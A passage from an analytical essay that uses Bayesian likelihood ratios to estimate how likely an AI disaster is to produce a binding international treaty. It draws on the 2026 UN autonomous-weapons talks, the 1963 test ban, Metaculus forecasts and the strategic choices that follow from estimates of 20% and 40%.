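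The oldest project on the list is the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human. On 21 November, governments ended a week of talks in Geneva by giving themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they didn't commit to making it binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The talks require consensus, so any one government could have blocked binding rules.

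The Geneva result is not strong evidence that the July break-in had no effect. Governments had been discussing these weapons for 14 years, and the break-in did not change the military reasons for opposing a ban. The result does show a drawback of negotiating by consensus. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided that problem in 1963 by finishing the test ban among themselves.

Of the responses to the 2026 incidents, only the company pauses clearly happened because of them. The incidents probably also helped bring about the incident channel, because the break-ins showed why it was needed, but nobody can say how much.

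### Why silence so far is weak evidence

No binding international limit has followed in the nearly five months since the break-in. Even if shocks usually bring limits, there would very likely be none this soon, because treaties take time. Their absence so far therefore gives the imagined reader only a weak reason to change her estimate of *s*.

Suppose that a fifth of the treaties that a shock will eventually bring would have arrived by now. Under H, where *s* is 0.7, the chance that the shock has already brought one is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. Under L, where *s* is 0.1, it is 2%. So the likelihood ratio for the silence is:

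(1 − 0.7 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.86 / 0.98 = 0.88

This lowers an estimate of 22% to 21%. The table shows how the silence would grow more informative if it lasted.

| Share of eventual treaties that would have come by now | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate, starting from 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.48 | 16% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 15% |

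The history of other shocks suggests that a fifth is, if anything, too high. The test ban took nine months and the Montreal Protocol two years. The Chernobyl conventions took only five months, but they did not set limits. If limits almost never arrive within five months, their absence so far is almost no evidence about whether they will come.

She had to correct for the background rate with the test ban, because that treaty might have been coming anyway, but she doesn't need to when no treaty follows a shock. In that case, neither the shock nor the background has produced one. The chance that the background has produced none is the same under H and L, so it cancels out of the ratio.

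As time passes, she must replace the ratio with a new one that covers the whole period. If there is still no limit by the date when half of all eventual treaties would have come, the new ratio will be 0.68. Multiplying it by the earlier 0.88 would count the first five months twice.

She could make a similar mistake by treating the disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as four separate shocks. Multiplying four ratios of 0.88 gives about 0.6, which would make the lack of an agreement look much more informative. But the incidents happened close together, and the same governments would probably respond to all of them with a single agreement, so its absence counts as one piece of evidence.

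The ratio of 0.88 also depends on treating *s* as the same for these breaches as for a disaster, even though the breaches did far less harm. Giving them a weight of 0.5 for this reason raises the ratio to 0.94. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, small incidents are almost no evidence of how governments would respond to a large one, and the ratio is close to 1.

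The promises that Trump and Xi made in November are slight evidence for H over L. If the reader thinks such promises are a fifth more likely under H than under L, they more than cancel the effect of the silence. But they may be weaker evidence than that, because Trump had other reasons to announce progress. His party had just done badly in the midterm elections, and he was under criticism for the outages. Leaving the promises out of the calculation is simpler and loses little, because the adjustment would be small and hard to justify.

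Small incidents may matter more for how they change *s* than for what they reveal about it. The new dialogue could become a place to draft a treaty, which would raise the chance of a limit after a later disaster. People could also get used to repeated breaches, which would lower that chance. The reader would have to allow for either change separately.

### Putting the parts together

The reader can now combine everything in one calculation. She starts at 22%, with odds of 1 to 4 on H. The cautious settings use values that each weaken the test ban as evidence:

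- The background rate in 1963 was 0.3, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.1.
- The fame probabilities are the 0.9 and 0.2 used earlier. Among famous crises, the share with a treaty is then 94% under H and 73% under L, and the ratio falls to 1.30.
- The similarity weight is 0.5, so she takes the square root of 1.30, which is 1.14.

The generous settings are a background rate of 0.1, the assumption that fame played no part in how she learned of the case, and full weight for 1963. Both sets use 0.88 for the silence since July.

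| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for 1963 | 1.14 | 3.8 |
| Estimate of *s* after 1963 | 23% | 39% |
| Likelihood ratio for the silence in 2026 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Estimate of *s* after both | 22% | 37% |

Taken at face value, the test ban raised her estimate from 22% to 48%. With the cautious settings, it raises her estimate by only about one percentage point, and less than half a year without a treaty cancels that increase. With the generous settings, most of the original increase remains.

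These two results show how far the same reader could reasonably move after hearing the same facts. The true value of *s* may lie outside the range between them. Every number behind them is either invented or a judgement.

### Which input matters most

To see which correction does the most work, the reader can change one setting at a time and leave out the 2026 incidents.

| Setting that changes | Starting from cautious (23%) | Starting from generous (39%) |
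|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 25% | 31% |
| Effect of fame | 26% | 29% |
| Similarity weight | 25% | 30% |

Fame matters slightly more than the other two corrections, but the three are close. Applying any one correction to the generous settings lowers the estimate by eight to eleven points. Removing any one from the cautious settings raises it by only one to three points, because the other two still keep it low. Someone who wants to rely on 1963 therefore has to win the argument over all three corrections, while a sceptic can bring the estimate much of the way down by winning one.

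The prior matters more than any of them. The next table repeats the full calculation, including the silence in 2026, with different starting probabilities for H.

| Prior probability of H | Estimate before any evidence | After, cautious | After, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| 7% | 14% | 14% | 22% |
| 20% | 22% | 22% | 37% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 56% |

The 7% row is for the imagined reader who based her starting estimate on fourteen other disasters and crises, two of which were followed by a binding limit. Even with the generous settings, she ends at only 22%. Her result differs by 15 points between the cautious and generous settings, less than the 27-point difference in the cautious result between the top and bottom rows.

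A forecaster would therefore probably learn more by making a better list of other shocks, especially obscure ones, than by doing more research on the missile crisis, because that list determines her starting estimate.

### What forecasters expected

These figures can be checked against published forecasts, although the available ones are old and come from few people. The forecasts are from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events.

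Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, in a copy from 15 October 2025, gives the chance that the United States and China will "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" as 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035, based on 22 forecasters. On 4 July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. The forecasts for 2030 and 2035 fell over the summer of 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

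In October 2025, 26 forecasters answered a similar question about whether such a treaty would "be signed by the US and China". They gave 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 50% by 2040. Some of the gap between the forecasts for the two questions makes sense, because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it, as the United States did with the comprehensive test ban of 1996. The gap may also partly reflect differences in who answered.

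These figures probably overstate the chance of a binding limit. A treaty that only monitored AI development would count for the Metaculus question, but it wouldn't restrict what anyone may build. The forecasts also cover futures with and without a disaster, so they don't give *s* directly.

They can still be used to test whether a reader's beliefs fit together. Let *d* be the chance of a disaster early enough to bring a treaty by 2030. Then:

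chance of a treaty by 2030 = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *s*

If the total is 16%, *d* × *s* can't be more than 16%. A reader who accepts the generous estimate of 37% for *s* must therefore put *d* at no more than about 43%, even if she thinks a treaty would never come without a disaster. If *s* is 22%, *d* could be as high as 73%. Anyone who expects an early disaster and believes disasters usually bring treaties must think the forecasters were too pessimistic.

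In the forecast closest to the question about disasters, made in October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if "before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people." That leaves 22% for a sufficient response, which matches the reader's starting estimate of *s*. The match means little because the two figures measure different things. A treaty as narrow as the test ban could be binding and still insufficient, and strict national laws might be sufficient without a treaty. The forecast also covers responses that would have come anyway, whereas *s* doesn't.

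More recently, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He was talking about current conditions rather than the aftermath of a disaster, so his view is mostly a reason to keep *q* low.

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, held a workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. In one of their scenarios, terrorists in 2026 use a language model to collect and forge blackmail material about politicians in five countries. The scandal leads to an international pause, and the United States proposes a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size. China resists at first, but joins because the treaty gives it access to AI chips.

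The offer works in the scenario because China is at least five years behind and needs the chips. Conditions in 2026 are less favourable, since Finke estimates the American lead at only about seven months. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought China was many years behind in making chips, so the offer might still have some value. The scenario is imagined, so it can't count as a success for *s*.

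### What a strategist would do at 20% and at 40%

The cautious and generous results are about 20% and 40%, and the difference matters for some decisions, such as whether a campaigner should press for a limit now or prepare a draft treaty for use after a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a disaster in the next ten years, and that a disaster is half as likely to bring a limit if nobody has a draft ready.

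If *s* is 20% with a draft and 10% without one, preparing the draft adds 0.3 × 0.1, or three percentage points, to the chance of a limit. If *s* is 40% with a draft and 20% without one, it adds six points. Both figures leave out the small chance that a limit was coming anyway. If pressing for a limit now would raise the chance of one by four points, the campaigner should press now in the first case and prepare the draft in the second.

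Suppose a disaster has just happened and a data centre operator can spend $10 million on equipment that records how its chips are used. If a binding limit follows, having the equipment early will save the operator $30 million, so the purchase is worthwhile only if the chance of a limit is above one in three. With a background rate of 5%, the total chance is 24% when *s* is 20% and 43% when *s* is 40%, so the operator should wait in the first case and buy in the second.

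Governments would also divide their effort differently. At 20%, officials should expect most disasters to pass without a treaty, so they would have good reason to concentrate on measures that work without one, such as national safety rules, and on making the US–China incident channel reliable. They could start on the channel by agreeing on what an incident is and who must answer a call. At 40%, slow research on how to check compliance is more worth funding, because negotiators are more likely to need it. A government that waits for the disaster before starting this research will probably be too late.

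Neither figure justifies hoping for a disaster. Even with a 40% chance of a binding limit, a disaster would certainly cause harm and would probably not lead to a limit.

A strategist has reason to begin with a narrow draft, whichever figure she prefers. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a natural candidate, because Trump and Xi have already accepted the principle and would give up much less than under a ceiling on training. Chesterman reports that a ban on AI in nuclear command and control also seems to be gaining support. A lawyer could start now on defining a "major" military operation and specifying what the human in charge must decide. The two governments could negotiate the text directly, and they are due to have another opportunity in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where the two leaders expect to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal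 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
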